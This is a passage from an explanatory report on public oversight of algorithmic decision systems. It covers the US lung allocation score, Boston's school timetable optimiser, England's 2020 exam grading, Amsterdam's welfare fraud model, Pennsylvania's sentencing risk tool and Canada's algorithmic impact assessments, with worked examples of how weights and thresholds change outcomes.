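This was a sensible use of the curve. The bend marks where shorter journeys start to lead to many more deaths, but someone still has to decide that the increase is too high. The simulations also used data that were more than eleven years old by the time the policy began, and they did not account for surgeons and procurement staff finding new ways around a ranking.

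Another analysis compared 10,000 policies with random weights. As the weight on biological disadvantages rose, patients with blood type O received more transplants and patients with other blood types received fewer, and eventually the gaps between blood groups grew. The committee used this to justify a fairly low weight of 5% for blood type. Papalexopoulos and colleagues say their method made a potentially contentious discussion civil and evidence-based, though they are assessing their own work.

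The board approved the committee's proposal in December 2021, and the new score took effect on 9 March 2023.

### Early results

Deaths on the waiting list appear to have fallen substantially. MedPath's *New Lung Allocation System Reduces Waitlist Deaths by 75% Since 2023 Implementation* reports on a conference study of 24,368 patients listed since February 2015. The article also says that patients were three times less likely to die while waiting, which would be a fall of about 67%, not 75%. The rules had also changed in November 2017, so the size of the improvement depends on which earlier period the researchers compared against. HRSA's representative later told the committee that nobody could attribute the improvements to the new score alone.

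A 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, finds that access seems to have improved for women, short candidates and some patients with many antibodies. But patients with blood type O and those with the most antibodies still had more difficulty. The network had already tried to help patients with blood type O in September 2023 by changing how it awarded blood-type points, while keeping the weight at 5%. Lungs also travelled further, and more of them went to patients out of turn.

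### Lungs that went out of turn

Blood type was still the committee's main concern when it met on 14 October 2025. The stated purpose of the meeting was to plan how to improve access for patients with blood type O (OPTN, 2025). But HRSA had found that procurement organisations were departing from the ranking more often since the score began, and the board told the committee to deal with that first. A new blood-type rule might not have its intended effect if staff did not follow the ranking.

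HRSA's representative said about 15% of lungs went out of sequence in 2024. The committee's vice chair explained that staff with a long list of candidates may try to place the organ quickly instead of working through every offer. Each hospital has an hour to answer the first notification and then 30 minutes for each of its candidates. One member estimated that going through the first 20 candidates could take at least 11 hours.

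HRSA wanted allocation to be orderly instead of arbitrary. Its representatives said that departures from the ranking, across all organs, had affected about 90% of waiting patients, and that lawsuits were diverting money from patient care. This argument is serious because the weights that the committee and board approved have no effect where staff bypass the ranking. A slightly worse formula that people follow might treat patients more fairly than a better one that they ignore.

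It was much less clear whether a higher weight for nearby patients would make people follow the formula. At the meeting on 13 November, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2025), a member asked whether the analysts could model compliance. An attendee replied that they could not, because human behaviour is too unpredictable. The analysts instead simulated how far lungs would travel and how many different hospitals would appear near the top of the list. They used both measures as proxies for logistical difficulty, which was itself a proxy for the temptation to depart from the ranking. The simulations could estimate some of the harm from a change but could not test whether it would improve compliance.

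At this meeting, the chair repeated that the committee would not endorse a policy that raised deaths on the waiting list. An attendee thought a large increase in the efficiency weight would add only two deaths for every 100 years patients spent waiting. One member suggested enforcing the existing rules instead, since some organisations broke them more often than others.

### Twelve votes for no change

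The committee met again on 17 November for a call scheduled to last an hour. OPTN (2025) lists three new ways of awarding points for distance, each with a proposed weight. At the time, the first 25 candidates on a typical list were spread across 16 hospitals.

| Option | Distance scale | Weight | Hospitals among first 25 candidates | Simulated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls to 50% of the points between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles | 18% | 14 | Stable up to about this weight |
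| 2 | Falls to 25% over the same distance | 15% | 14 | Slight rise, within the margin of error |
| 3 | As option 2, but with full points for the first 100 miles | 10% | 15 | Start to rise even at this weight |

All three options shortened the median travel distance by about 100 nautical miles. In October, according to OPTN (2025), the chair had warned that changing the distance scales might reduce the supply of lungs for children, short candidates and those with blood type O. The new simulations showed little effect on candidates with blood type O, but short candidates and children could lose some access, with Option 2 reducing children's access the least.

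A result "within the margin of error" offered limited reassurance. A representative of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses data for the network, pointed out that waiting-list deaths are uncommon, so a real increase can be hard to detect over a short period. Patients who waited longer might also survive until their transplant but be much sicker by then, which a count of deaths would miss. The representative also noted that women are more likely to be short, so a rule that disadvantages short people also widens the gap between the sexes.

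Several members wanted three to six more months of data, because out-of-sequence allocation had fallen in the previous two months without any change to the score. Others wanted to try the efficiency measures that the board had approved but nobody had put into practice. The member who had estimated 11 hours for 20 candidates said that replies took the same time however far apart the hospitals were. The change could also backfire if hospitals went out of sequence to help the short or blood type O patients it disadvantaged.

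Twelve members voted for no change, and the minutes record no votes for the other options. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on acting. Nine chose option 2, and three abstained.

On 20 November the board approved 15% by 30 votes to 2. OPTN (2025) reports that members discussed how urgent the problem was and whether the recent improvement would last once people felt less closely watched. They also considered other organs, because the network had paused work on similar scores for them.

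The board's published summary reports that the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with making a change at that time. It gives the fallback vote, nine in favour and three abstentions, but omits the twelve votes for no change. The committee's chair presented the work at the meeting and may have told the board about those twelve votes. But someone who read only the summary could easily take the nine votes as support for a change that none of those members had recommended.

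Naming a fallback was still reasonable, because the committee could advise but not veto. If it had refused to choose, the board might have picked an option that was worse for children. The safer course for an advisory body in this position is to put its first answer and its fallback in a single resolution, so that nobody can report the fallback without the first answer.

### What the new weight did to the ranking

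Changing a weight by five percentage points can change who gets a lung. In a hypothetical case, candidate A has 2 of the 10 points for placement efficiency, which depends on distance, and 40 of the 90 points for everything else. Candidate B has 8 and 33, so A leads by 42 to 41. If placement efficiency counted for 15 points and everything else were scaled down to 85, B would lead by about 43 to 41.

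The new weights multiply the first number by 85/90 and the second by 15/10:

| | Other points | Efficiency points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| B, before | 33 | 8 | 41 |
| A, after | 37.8 | 3 | 40.8 |
| B, after | 31.2 | 12 | 43.2 |

Patient A was 1 point ahead and is now 2.4 points behind, although neither patient's health nor distance from the donor has changed.

This calculation leaves out the other half of the real change. The board's decision also brought in the new distance scale from option 2, and for many patients the scale matters more than the weight. The network's published formulas give the following points:

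| Distance from donor, in nautical miles | Old scale, 10% weight | Old scale, 15% weight | New scale, 15% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| 400 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 3.8 |

Under the old rules, a patient 400 miles from the donor had an advantage of about 1.3 points over one 1,000 miles away. Raising the weight alone would have increased this to 1.9 points. Because the scale also changed, the advantage is now 9 points, nearly twice the maximum for blood type, antibodies or height.

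Suppose C, 1,000 miles away, has 40 of the 90 other points under the old weights, and D, 400 miles away, has 36. Under the old weights, C would lead by 47.2 to 44.4. With only the higher weight, C would still lead, by 48.5 to 46.7. With the new scale as well, D would lead by 46.8 to 41.5.

The board's resolution sets the weight at 15% and takes the extra five points proportionally from the other attributes, but it mentions the distance scale only as "the approved rating scale", without describing it. A week earlier, the vice chair had reminded the committee that changing a scale could have a powerful effect, as the 2023 blood-type correction had shown. He also worried that the new curves could move the system back towards the older one, which used circles drawn around the donor's hospital.

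Anyone with a calculator can check these figures, because the network publishes the formulas. To check a change to a reward model, a committee would have to score a large set of answers with the old and new versions and look for answers whose rank changed.

### An emergency with time to spare

The board used an emergency procedure that let it make the change before asking for public comment. The amendment lasts for twelve months after it takes effect, unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it after the public has commented.

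In February 2026, OPTN (2026) described the emergency change as still waiting for implementation, and as a response to a directive from HRSA. It took effect on 7 May, 168 days after the vote. The comment period came afterwards and lasted about six and a half weeks, from 20 May to 3 July (OPTN, 2026). The network could have held the consultation before the change took effect and still had more than three months to spare.

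In a letter of 24 February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other organisations asked when the public would be able to comment, when the change would start and why the board had overridden its experts. They also argued that the problem of out-of-sequence lungs had largely resolved itself, and that the change would take points from patients who were already hard to match. In a further letter in April, patient groups objected that the board had given no clinical evidence to justify emergency action. They thought it unsafe to make the change with little modelling beforehand and rely on finding problems afterwards.

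The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also opposed the change. In a statement quoted by the Lung Transplant Foundation, it argued that a major change needs rigorous evidence both that a problem exists and that the remedy works. The board had better evidence that the problem existed than that the remedy would work.

Nearly 350 people had used the foundation's online tool to send comments before the final days of the consultation. Many of the published comments repeat the same paragraphs, so the number of comments mainly reflects how well the campaign organised its supporters. Some individual comments added information that the board lacked. For example, Vikram Pattanayak, who directs a tissue-matching laboratory, commented on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* web page that he saw no modelling of patients with many antibodies, who need access to a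 large number of donors to find a compatible one.

The Hermansky-Pudlak Syndrome Network explained why this matters for people with that rare disease, which can destroy the lungs and also causes severe bleeding. Because of the bleeding, many patients need platelet transfusions, which can lead them to develop antibodies that make a matching donor harder to find. A patient who was also short or had blood type O would lose points on several attributes at once, and separate results for each group could miss that combination.

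LifeLink of Florida, a procurement organisation, accepted that the board had the right to overrule its committee. It asked the board to acknowledge the committee's recommendation openly and explain why it did not follow it. LifeLink's executive director, Darren Lahrman, submitted the comment and is also listed as attending the November board meeting. The summary does not record how individual members voted.

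The consultation also had practical problems. On 5 June a board member complained that no new comments had appeared on the website since 22 May, and staff traced this to a fault in the page display (OPTN, 2026). Another member asked for a public dashboard that separated out-of-sequence allocation by organ, which would help people judge the lung change. The dashboard was still in development, so the public had to comment without it.

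The network plans to evaluate the change by comparing the period since 7 May 2026 with several earlier ones, including the nine months before it, when out-of-sequence allocation was already getting closer attention. Including those months is right, because a comparison with 2024 would make earlier improvements look like effects of the new score. The committee will receive monthly figures on deaths, transplants and departures from the ranking, with separate results for groups such as short patients and those with many antibodies.

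Under the resolution in OPTN's November summary, the board must vote again to make the change permanent. OPTN's (2026) agenda for the July board meeting, the first after the consultation closed, did not include the subject. Without a further decision, the emergency change will expire in May 2027, after patients have received lungs under it for a year.

### An earlier objection to life-years

In an earlier debate about kidneys, public objections came soon enough to change the objective. The network had considered ranking patients by life-years from transplant, which is how much longer a patient is expected to live with a new kidney than without one. In a hypothetical case where a 30-year-old would gain 15 years and a 65-year-old would gain 6, ranking by this measure alone would put the younger patient first.

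This objective would get the most years of life from the available kidneys. But older patients generally have fewer years to gain, and many people thought it unfair to put them at the back of the queue for that reason. The network dropped the idea after public objections.

OPTN later put forward a kidney proposal that kept longer survival as one of several aims. The proposal was meant to increase the survival benefit of transplants, use more of the donated kidneys and improve access for patients who are hard to match. It included a broader definition of waiting time and a sliding scale of points for patients with antibodies.

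People could object to the life-years rule without studying a formula, because its effect on older patients was easy to see. It is much harder for a patient to see the effect of raising the weight on "placement efficiency" from 10% to 15%, and harder still to see the effect of the new distance curve. The lung score also includes a limited version of the life-years idea. Nearly a quarter of its points reward expected survival after a transplant, but only over the first five years, so a young patient gets no extra points for the decades that might follow.

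## Four cases of public bodies deciding on an algorithm

In December 2017, Boston's school district published a list of new start times for most of its schools, produced with an algorithm. Families could easily see how the change would affect them, whereas few lung patients can tell how the new weights changed their place in the queue. The district withdrew the list fifteen days later. Officials in England, Amsterdam and Pennsylvania have also put an algorithm before a public body or the general public. The four cases differ in what people saw before they answered and in whether their answer was binding.

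Only Amsterdam's system used machine learning. Boston used an optimiser, a program that searches for the arrangement that best meets stated aims. England adjusted exam grades with a statistical formula, and Pennsylvania added up points. Unlike with a reward model, a patient reader could work out what each of these systems rewarded. People therefore argued mainly about the objectives and their effects.

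### Boston's school timetable

Boston's 125 public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that one bus could serve several schools. According to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), 73% of secondary pupils began at or before 8:00, which American paediatricians consider too early, and a third of elementary pupils did not finish until 4:10 p.m. The most popular start was between 8:00 and 8:30, but giving every school that time would have made busing much more expensive. A team from MIT built an optimiser to search for a better timetable.

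In *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a set of slides for the school committee that governs the district, Boston Public Schools officials said they had engaged about 20,000 people. Around half of that figure was website visits. Most of the rest were the 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff who answered a survey, rating possible start times from 1 (strongly dislike) to 7 (strongly like). The question did not cover how much a family would mind moving from its current time to a different one.

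On 6 December the committee voted unanimously for a policy that prioritized starting high schools after 8:00 and dismissing elementary pupils before 4:00, NBC Boston reported. Families learned their school's new time the following evening, when the list "dropped like a bomb", according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017).

The timetable served the committee's aims well. The share of secondary pupils starting after 8:00 would have risen from 27% to over 94%, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 would have fallen from 33% to 15%. Start times would also have been more equal across racial groups. The law professor Ellen Goodman reports in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that about 54% of pupils in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and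 9:00. Under the schedule then in place, this was the most common slot only for white pupils, 39% of whom had it.

But 84% of schools had to change their start times, and 17 elementary schools had to move theirs by two hours or more, some from 9:30 to 7:15. Parents of young children faced extra childcare in the afternoons, and nearly 9,000 people signed a petition. The MIT team noticed that most critics at one meeting came from wealthier areas. However, the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also objected, because parents in low-paid jobs have the least freedom to rearrange their hours. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new times. In a letter reprinted in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he admitted that they had caused more disruption than the district intended.

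The optimiser had given too little weight to disruption. Suppose a timetable's score is its average benefit minus *λ* times the average change in hours. In an invented example, plan P brings 3 points of benefit and moves schools by two hours on average, while plan Q brings 2 points and moves them by half an hour. If *λ* is 0, P scores 3 and Q scores 2. If *λ* is 1, P scores 1 and Q scores 1.5. When a committee approves a list of benefits without discussing change, the analysts choose *λ*. In Boston, the weight given to change mattered more to many families than any benefit on the list.

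Goodman thinks families might have chosen more stability and less equity if they could have tried the model before its release. She also accepts that too many might have rejected the change however well officials explained it. The district kept the optimiser's bus routes, which save an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year, but gave up as much as $15 million in savings from the new start times.

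Two of the MIT researchers later helped San Francisco change its school times, and this time they built a tool for exploring the options. According to UVA Darden, the business school where one of them now works, the new program used a rougher estimate of bus costs and could produce a timetable in tens of seconds instead of 30 minutes. Policymakers ticked boxes in a spreadsheet to set their constraints and compared the results. The district adopted new times in 2021 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year. A survey a year later suggested that most elementary school parents and staff approved.

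This makes it more plausible that a better process would have helped Boston, but San Francisco also had to comply with a state law, and its schools were reopening after months of online teaching. It is also unclear how far parents took part. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) lists them among the tools' users, whereas UVA Darden describes the users as policymakers.

### England's exam grades

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, also won support for its aims before people saw their results. When the government cancelled the summer exams of 2020 because of the pandemic, Ofqual had to find another way to grade A-levels, which most English universities use to select students. Ministers told it to keep the spread of grades as close as possible to that of earlier years. In April it consulted the public on the aims of its method. The main aim was to give pupils the grades they would most likely have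 achieved in the exams. The others were to avoid disadvantaging any group and to be easy to explain. Most of the more than 12,000 responses supported the aims.

A pupil could easily read the main aim as a promise about their own work. But Ofqual's formula first worked out how many of each grade a whole class should get. Schools submitted a grade for each pupil, along with a ranking of the pupils in each subject. For most classes, the formula ignored the submitted grades and predicted the share of pupils at each grade as

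*c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years. A national model uses pupils' earlier exam results to predict this share, giving *q* for the current class and *p* for the school's previous classes. The variable *r* is the fraction of the current class whose earlier results were available.

Suppose that in a class of 30, *c* is 10% for the top grade, *q* is 16%, *p* is 12% and *r* is 0.75. The predicted share is 13%, or about four pupils. If the teachers had given eight pupils the top grade, the four they ranked lowest of those eight would drop a grade. A pupil's work could affect their rank, but not the number of top grades available to the class.

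The formula was unreliable for very small classes, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for them. Those grades were generous on average, and small classes were more common in private schools, so the share of A and A* grades rose more there than in state comprehensives. No supporter of the aim of avoiding disadvantage had voted for this result, which followed from a technical decision about class size.

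Pupils received their results on 13 August. About 39% of the A-level grades were lower than their teachers had submitted. Ofqual published the full method the same day, so schools could not study it beforehand. After four days of protest, Ofqual gave pupils the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated grade in each subject. The share of top grades rose to about 38%, from about 25% in 2019. This abandoned the ministers' aim of keeping grades in line with earlier years and left universities with more qualified applicants than they had planned for.

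### Amsterdam's check on welfare applications

In Amsterdam, benefit recipients and their representatives objected to Smart Check before it had affected anyone. The city began designing the system in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to send for investigation, a decision made by caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes the project using city documents and interviews. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

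In late 2021 city staff took the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, staff explained the model's purpose, data and factors, the analysis of bias, and the effect on their work. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. Members thought that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, and that processing applicants' personal data in this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

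The council's answer was about whether the system should exist, but the developers treated it as advice on design. They removed age and some other variables and carried on. Like the lung committee, the council could not stop them. Its members took no further part in the project.

They had also given their advice two months before the most useful evidence was available. In May 2022 analysts ran the model on about eleven months of recent applications and found that it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

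Whether such a model is biased, and against whom, depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports obtained figures for the original model that the city could have read in several ways:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
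| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

There appears to be a bias against foreigners in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants in the last, because a flag on a Dutch person was more often wrong. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. That choice is defensible, but it is as much a value judgement as the aims Boston's committee voted on, and the city's staff made it themselves.

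They then retrained the model. They gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among past cases that had merited investigation, and did the opposite among cases that had not. This almost closed the gap between the two nationality groups, but it also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which nobody was trying to correct.

In 2023 the city used the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. The accounts of this pilot disagree:

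| | The city's account | The joint investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to August | June to August, according to Lighthouse Reports |
| Performance | Appeared better than the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged | Flagged more people and was no better than caseworkers at choosing them |
| Bias | Inconclusive | Women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others |

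The city supplied the figures for the journalists' analysis, so both sides relied on the city's data. Their disagreement about performance is hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so any comparison with caseworkers has to use figures from an earlier period.

On bias, both accounts could be right, because a pilot of this size can fail to show that a model is fair without proving that it is unfair. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were men and half were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but a gap at least that large would occur about one time in six by chance alone.

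One fault was easy to trace to the training data. The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which had been merited, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A model trained on such a sample will overestimate how often there are problems. Lighthouse Reports thinks that the threshold of 0.56 was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. The reversal of the bias was harder to explain or correct.

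In November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project because he could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had advised the city, had urged him to stop that month. Some project staff wanted another year to refine the model.

The elected city council had learned about the pilot only in the month the city planned to start it. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked. The council formally agreed to the alderman's decision on 17 April 2024, when it had little left to decide.

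The city describes citizen participation as crucial. The Participation Council got variables removed, but the alderman did not stop the project until twenty months after the council had asked him to, when a pilot had gone badly. The city discontinued the council in 2024, so its members will not advise on what comes next. Caseworkers have gone back to screening applications, although the city's own tests found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The system's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists it as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more accurate than staff.

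### Pennsylvania's sentencing tool

In 2010 state lawmakers ordered the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, which writes guidelines for criminal courts, to produce and adopt a tool that estimates the risk of an offender committing another crime. They wanted to reduce the prison population by finding people who could safely receive punishments other than prison, according to the Associated Press' *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019).

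The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing published five proposals between 2015 and 2019. According to Senator Sharif Street, an opponent of the tool, the commission expected to adopt the third in June 2018 but postponed the vote after two days of hearings. The fourth, published that November, drew more criticism at five hearings. The commission's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) sets out the fifth version and gives reasons for each change.

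| | November 2018 | July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Any new offence, and separately a crime against a person | Any new offence |
| Score that counts as high risk | 10 or more out of 18 | 12 or more out of 18 |
| What the judge sees | The risk category, the factors behind it and the tool's accuracy | A note recommending a further report, identical for low and high risk |
| One point for being male | Yes | Yes |

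The commission dropped the separate scale for crimes against a person because just under 5% of offenders later committed one, and the predictions produced too many false alarms.

The argument about the remaining scale turned on two ways of counting errors. A team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University, whom the commission had asked to review the tool, checked it against the records of 45,852 offenders:

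| | Did not reoffend | Reoffended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted low risk | 19,431 | 3,507 | 22,938 |
| Predicted high risk | 10,967 | 11,947 | 22,914 |

The students pointed out that 48% of the people labelled high-risk did not reoffend, and recommended using only the low-risk predictions. The commission replied that the tool had correctly identified 77% of those who did reoffend. The ACLU of Pennsylvania, a civil liberties group, called the high-risk label "no better than a coin toss".

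That comparison understates the tool's accuracy. Of the offenders whom the tool picked, 52% reoffended, compared with about 34% if the commission had picked half of the offenders by tossing a coin. The critics' underlying point is still sound, because a person labelled high risk was almost as likely not to reoffend as to reoffend. The figures also come from dividing the offenders into two nearly equal groups. The commission's proposed threshold of 10 would have labelled only about 16% of them as high risk, so the figures do not give the error rate at that threshold.

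The students also suggested raising that threshold to 12, which would reduce the high-risk group to just under 5% of offenders. The commission was reluctant. It argued that its existing thresholds, set at one standard deviation above and below the average score, avoided the "political/unsystematic" weighing of one kind of error against the other. But choosing any threshold involves that trade-off, even if the choice follows a statistical rule. The commission eventually voted for 12.

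Pennsylvania kept the point for being male, despite concerns that this was unconstitutional, because its staff had calculated the effect of removing it. Men's scores would fall by a point, but so would the thresholds, so men would stay in the same risk categories and women would in effect move up. The share of women classed as high risk would rise from 7.9% to 14%, and the share classed as low risk would fall from 30.5% to 17.3%. Amsterdam removed age from its model because the Participation Council thought it discriminatory. Pennsylvania's calculation shows why a body should ask what the effects would be before it removes such a factor, since the removal can hurt the group it was meant to protect.

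The state's bar association, which had voted unanimously to recommend rejecting the tool, suggested hiding the score from judges as a better way to use the tool. Defendants are less likely to suffer from a label that the judge never sees. But the note is the same for low and high scores, so the judge also can't tell which defendants were rated as safe, the group lawmakers originally wanted the tool to find.

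The commission approved the tool by 7 votes to 2 on 5 September 2019, after three more hearings in August. The final version calls for "additional information" and drops an earlier plan for probation officers to do a second risk assessment. The state legislature could still have rejected the tool. Seven Democrats had sponsored a bill to repeal the requirement, which was already before the Senate. The bill died there, according to LegiScan's *PA SB474* (2019).

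The tool has been in effect since 1 July 2020, and the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page still lists it. The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*, in the version current in November 2024, require courts to use it for most felonies and misdemeanours other than drink-driving. A judge must consider the additional information if someone provides it. Courts are encouraged but not required to arrange for that, so in a county that makes no arrangements, the tool may do little more than print a note on a form.

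### Refusal and correction

People can object that a system should not exist or that it should have a different objective. In three of the four cases, the objectors got a different remedy from the one they asked for.

| | Who was asked, and about what | What the main objectors wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | School committee, on a policy | A delay and a gentler timetable | The district dropped the new times |
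| England | The public, on aims | Teachers' grades | The regulator dropped the calculated grades |
| Amsterdam | Participation Council, on a whole model | No system | Developers changed the model, and the alderman ended it later |
| Pennsylvania | Sentencing commission, on a complete tool | No system | The commission changed the tool and adopted it |

Boston could probably have corrected its algorithm. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, argued that no school's start time should change by more than an hour from one year to the next, and a limit like that can be built into an optimiser. But the district had published the timetable only nine months before it was due to begin, and by then many parents wanted nothing more to do with the algorithm. England had even less time to make corrections, because universities were already filling their places.

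Rejecting a system also means accepting another objective. Boston kept less equal start times, England accepted a sharp rise in grades, and Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, who had their own biases. Each of these may have been the better choice, but the people who objected did not have to compare the system with the alternative.

Pennsylvania's commission made the most precise corrections, but it had years to work and its staff had calculated the effects of the main alternatives, such as three ways of handling gender. Cnaf's working group asked for a similar comparison when it questioned the €600 target, and did not get one. The survival of Pennsylvania's tool is weaker evidence that the process worked well, because the law required the commission to adopt a tool and because defendants can't see their scores and so can't hold them up at a protest the way pupils in England did with their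 results.

These four cases can't show how often public approval improves an objective. They are well documented largely because people fought over them, and a body that quietly approved a system, good or bad, would attract far less attention. Other factors also influenced each case. Amsterdam's alderman made his decision nearly three years after the Dutch government resigned over false accusations of fraud against nearly 35,000 parents, many of whom an algorithm had flagged. He might have been just as cautious if the Participation Council had never met. None of the four cases gave the people affected a vote that could stop the system, so they offer no direct evidence on how such a vote would work.

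## Impact assessments and laws that require approval

Officials in Boston and Amsterdam largely decided for themselves what to tell the public about an algorithm, and when. Some governments have made part of this disclosure a legal duty. They usually require officials to write an impact assessment, a structured document on a system's purpose, risks and safeguards, before the system goes into use. A few laws also give someone the right to reject the system.

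### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required federal departments to assess automated systems since 2019. The rule applies when a system makes or supports a decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as a decision on a visa or a benefit. Before using the system, the department must fill in a questionnaire and publish the results.

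The questionnaire is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risks, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce them, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system is assigned.

| Level | Risk score | Who had to approve the system in 2023 | Who would approve it under a 2024 draft |
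|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | Nobody | Assistant deputy minister |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | Nobody | Assistant deputy minister |
| III: high | 51–75% | Deputy head | Deputy head |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | Treasury Board | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is the senior official responsible for the programme, the deputy head is the civil servant who runs the department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. The last column comes from *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft that the Government of Canada circulated for comment. At least part of the draft seems to have taken effect, because by May 2026 departments had to approve their assessments as well as review and update them.

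The level also determines the safeguards. At least one expert must review a system at level II or III, and at least two must review a system at level IV. The experts may work for another part of government or for a paid contractor. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision in each case.

Any approval for a system below level IV comes from inside the department that wants it. The approving official approves the system as a whole, and the directive does not require a separate decision on its objective. The directive also does not require departments to publish refusals, so a deputy head could turn down a system without leaving a public record. As a result, nobody can calculate a refusal rate from the published assessments.

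### How the points add up

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire scored with weights and thresholds. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that Treasury Board staff set the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, and questions about effects on people, such as on their rights, health and finances, are worth up to 52.

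Suppose a system scores 90 points for risk, or 53%, which puts it at level III. If the department also scores at least 80% on the safeguard questions, which takes 62 of the 77 points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system drops to level II. Under the 2023 version of the directive, it would then have needed no approval and could have decided cases without a human.

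Questions about consultation account for 10 of the 77 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still score 67, more than enough for the reduction. Consultation can mean talking to federal colleagues as well as to the people affected. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends including affected groups in consultations on the expert review "where possible", which leaves the choice to the department.

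Staff who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is cautious for questions about safeguards, since the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm, but incautious for questions about risk, because an unknown risk is scored as a low one.

### What the published assessments reveal

Anyone asked to approve an objective would need to find it in the assessment. The tool's risk areas include the reasons for automating, the expected performance, how well the system's outputs can be explained and how it uses protected characteristics. The official description of these areas does not mention the choice of target, weights or threshold. A department could probably answer all 106 questions about a model like Cnaf's without explaining why it chose €600 rather than €1,000.

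The 2024 draft came closer to requiring such details. At level II and above, a person refused a benefit or service would receive an explanation of the main factors, which might include "scoring or weights of certain factors". This would help people appeal, but an approving body would need the same information before the system started.

According to Kaye, Canadian agencies had published 22 assessments by August 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect. Nearly half came from the immigration department. That is a small number compared with the 409 systems, from 42 departments and agencies, in the federal AI register that opened in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409.

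The two figures are not directly comparable. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers only systems used in administrative decisions, so many systems in the register don't need an assessment. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The remaining 57 or so are still more than twice the number of assessments, but the register is over a year newer, and some of these systems may not affect anyone's rights. The gap is a reason to look for missing assessments, but it doesn't prove that departments broke the rule.

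Neither count covers how many assessments state a target, weights or a threshold, or how many involved affected people. The register would not provide these numbers either. Its fields include each system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and results. Das and colleagues found that the register tends to present AI as a reliable tool and leave out the staff judgement, training and handling of uncertainty that the tool depends on.

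Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort temporary visa applications by risk, and has published an impact assessment and an expert review of it. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The documents stressed transparency, safeguards and limited effects. The applicants could not tell how officials reached decisions, so they compared their cases and tried to infer the criteria. They also found waiting a serious burden, which the assessment did not adequately capture.

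People who post on Reddit about visas are probably more anxious or dissatisfied than most applicants, and they can't know whether the model caused a particular delay. Even so, the comparison shows an effect that the department could have asked about in advance. Sorting applications determines who waits, so a questionnaire about the final decision can miss much of what a sorting model does.

### The European Union's assessment of fundamental rights

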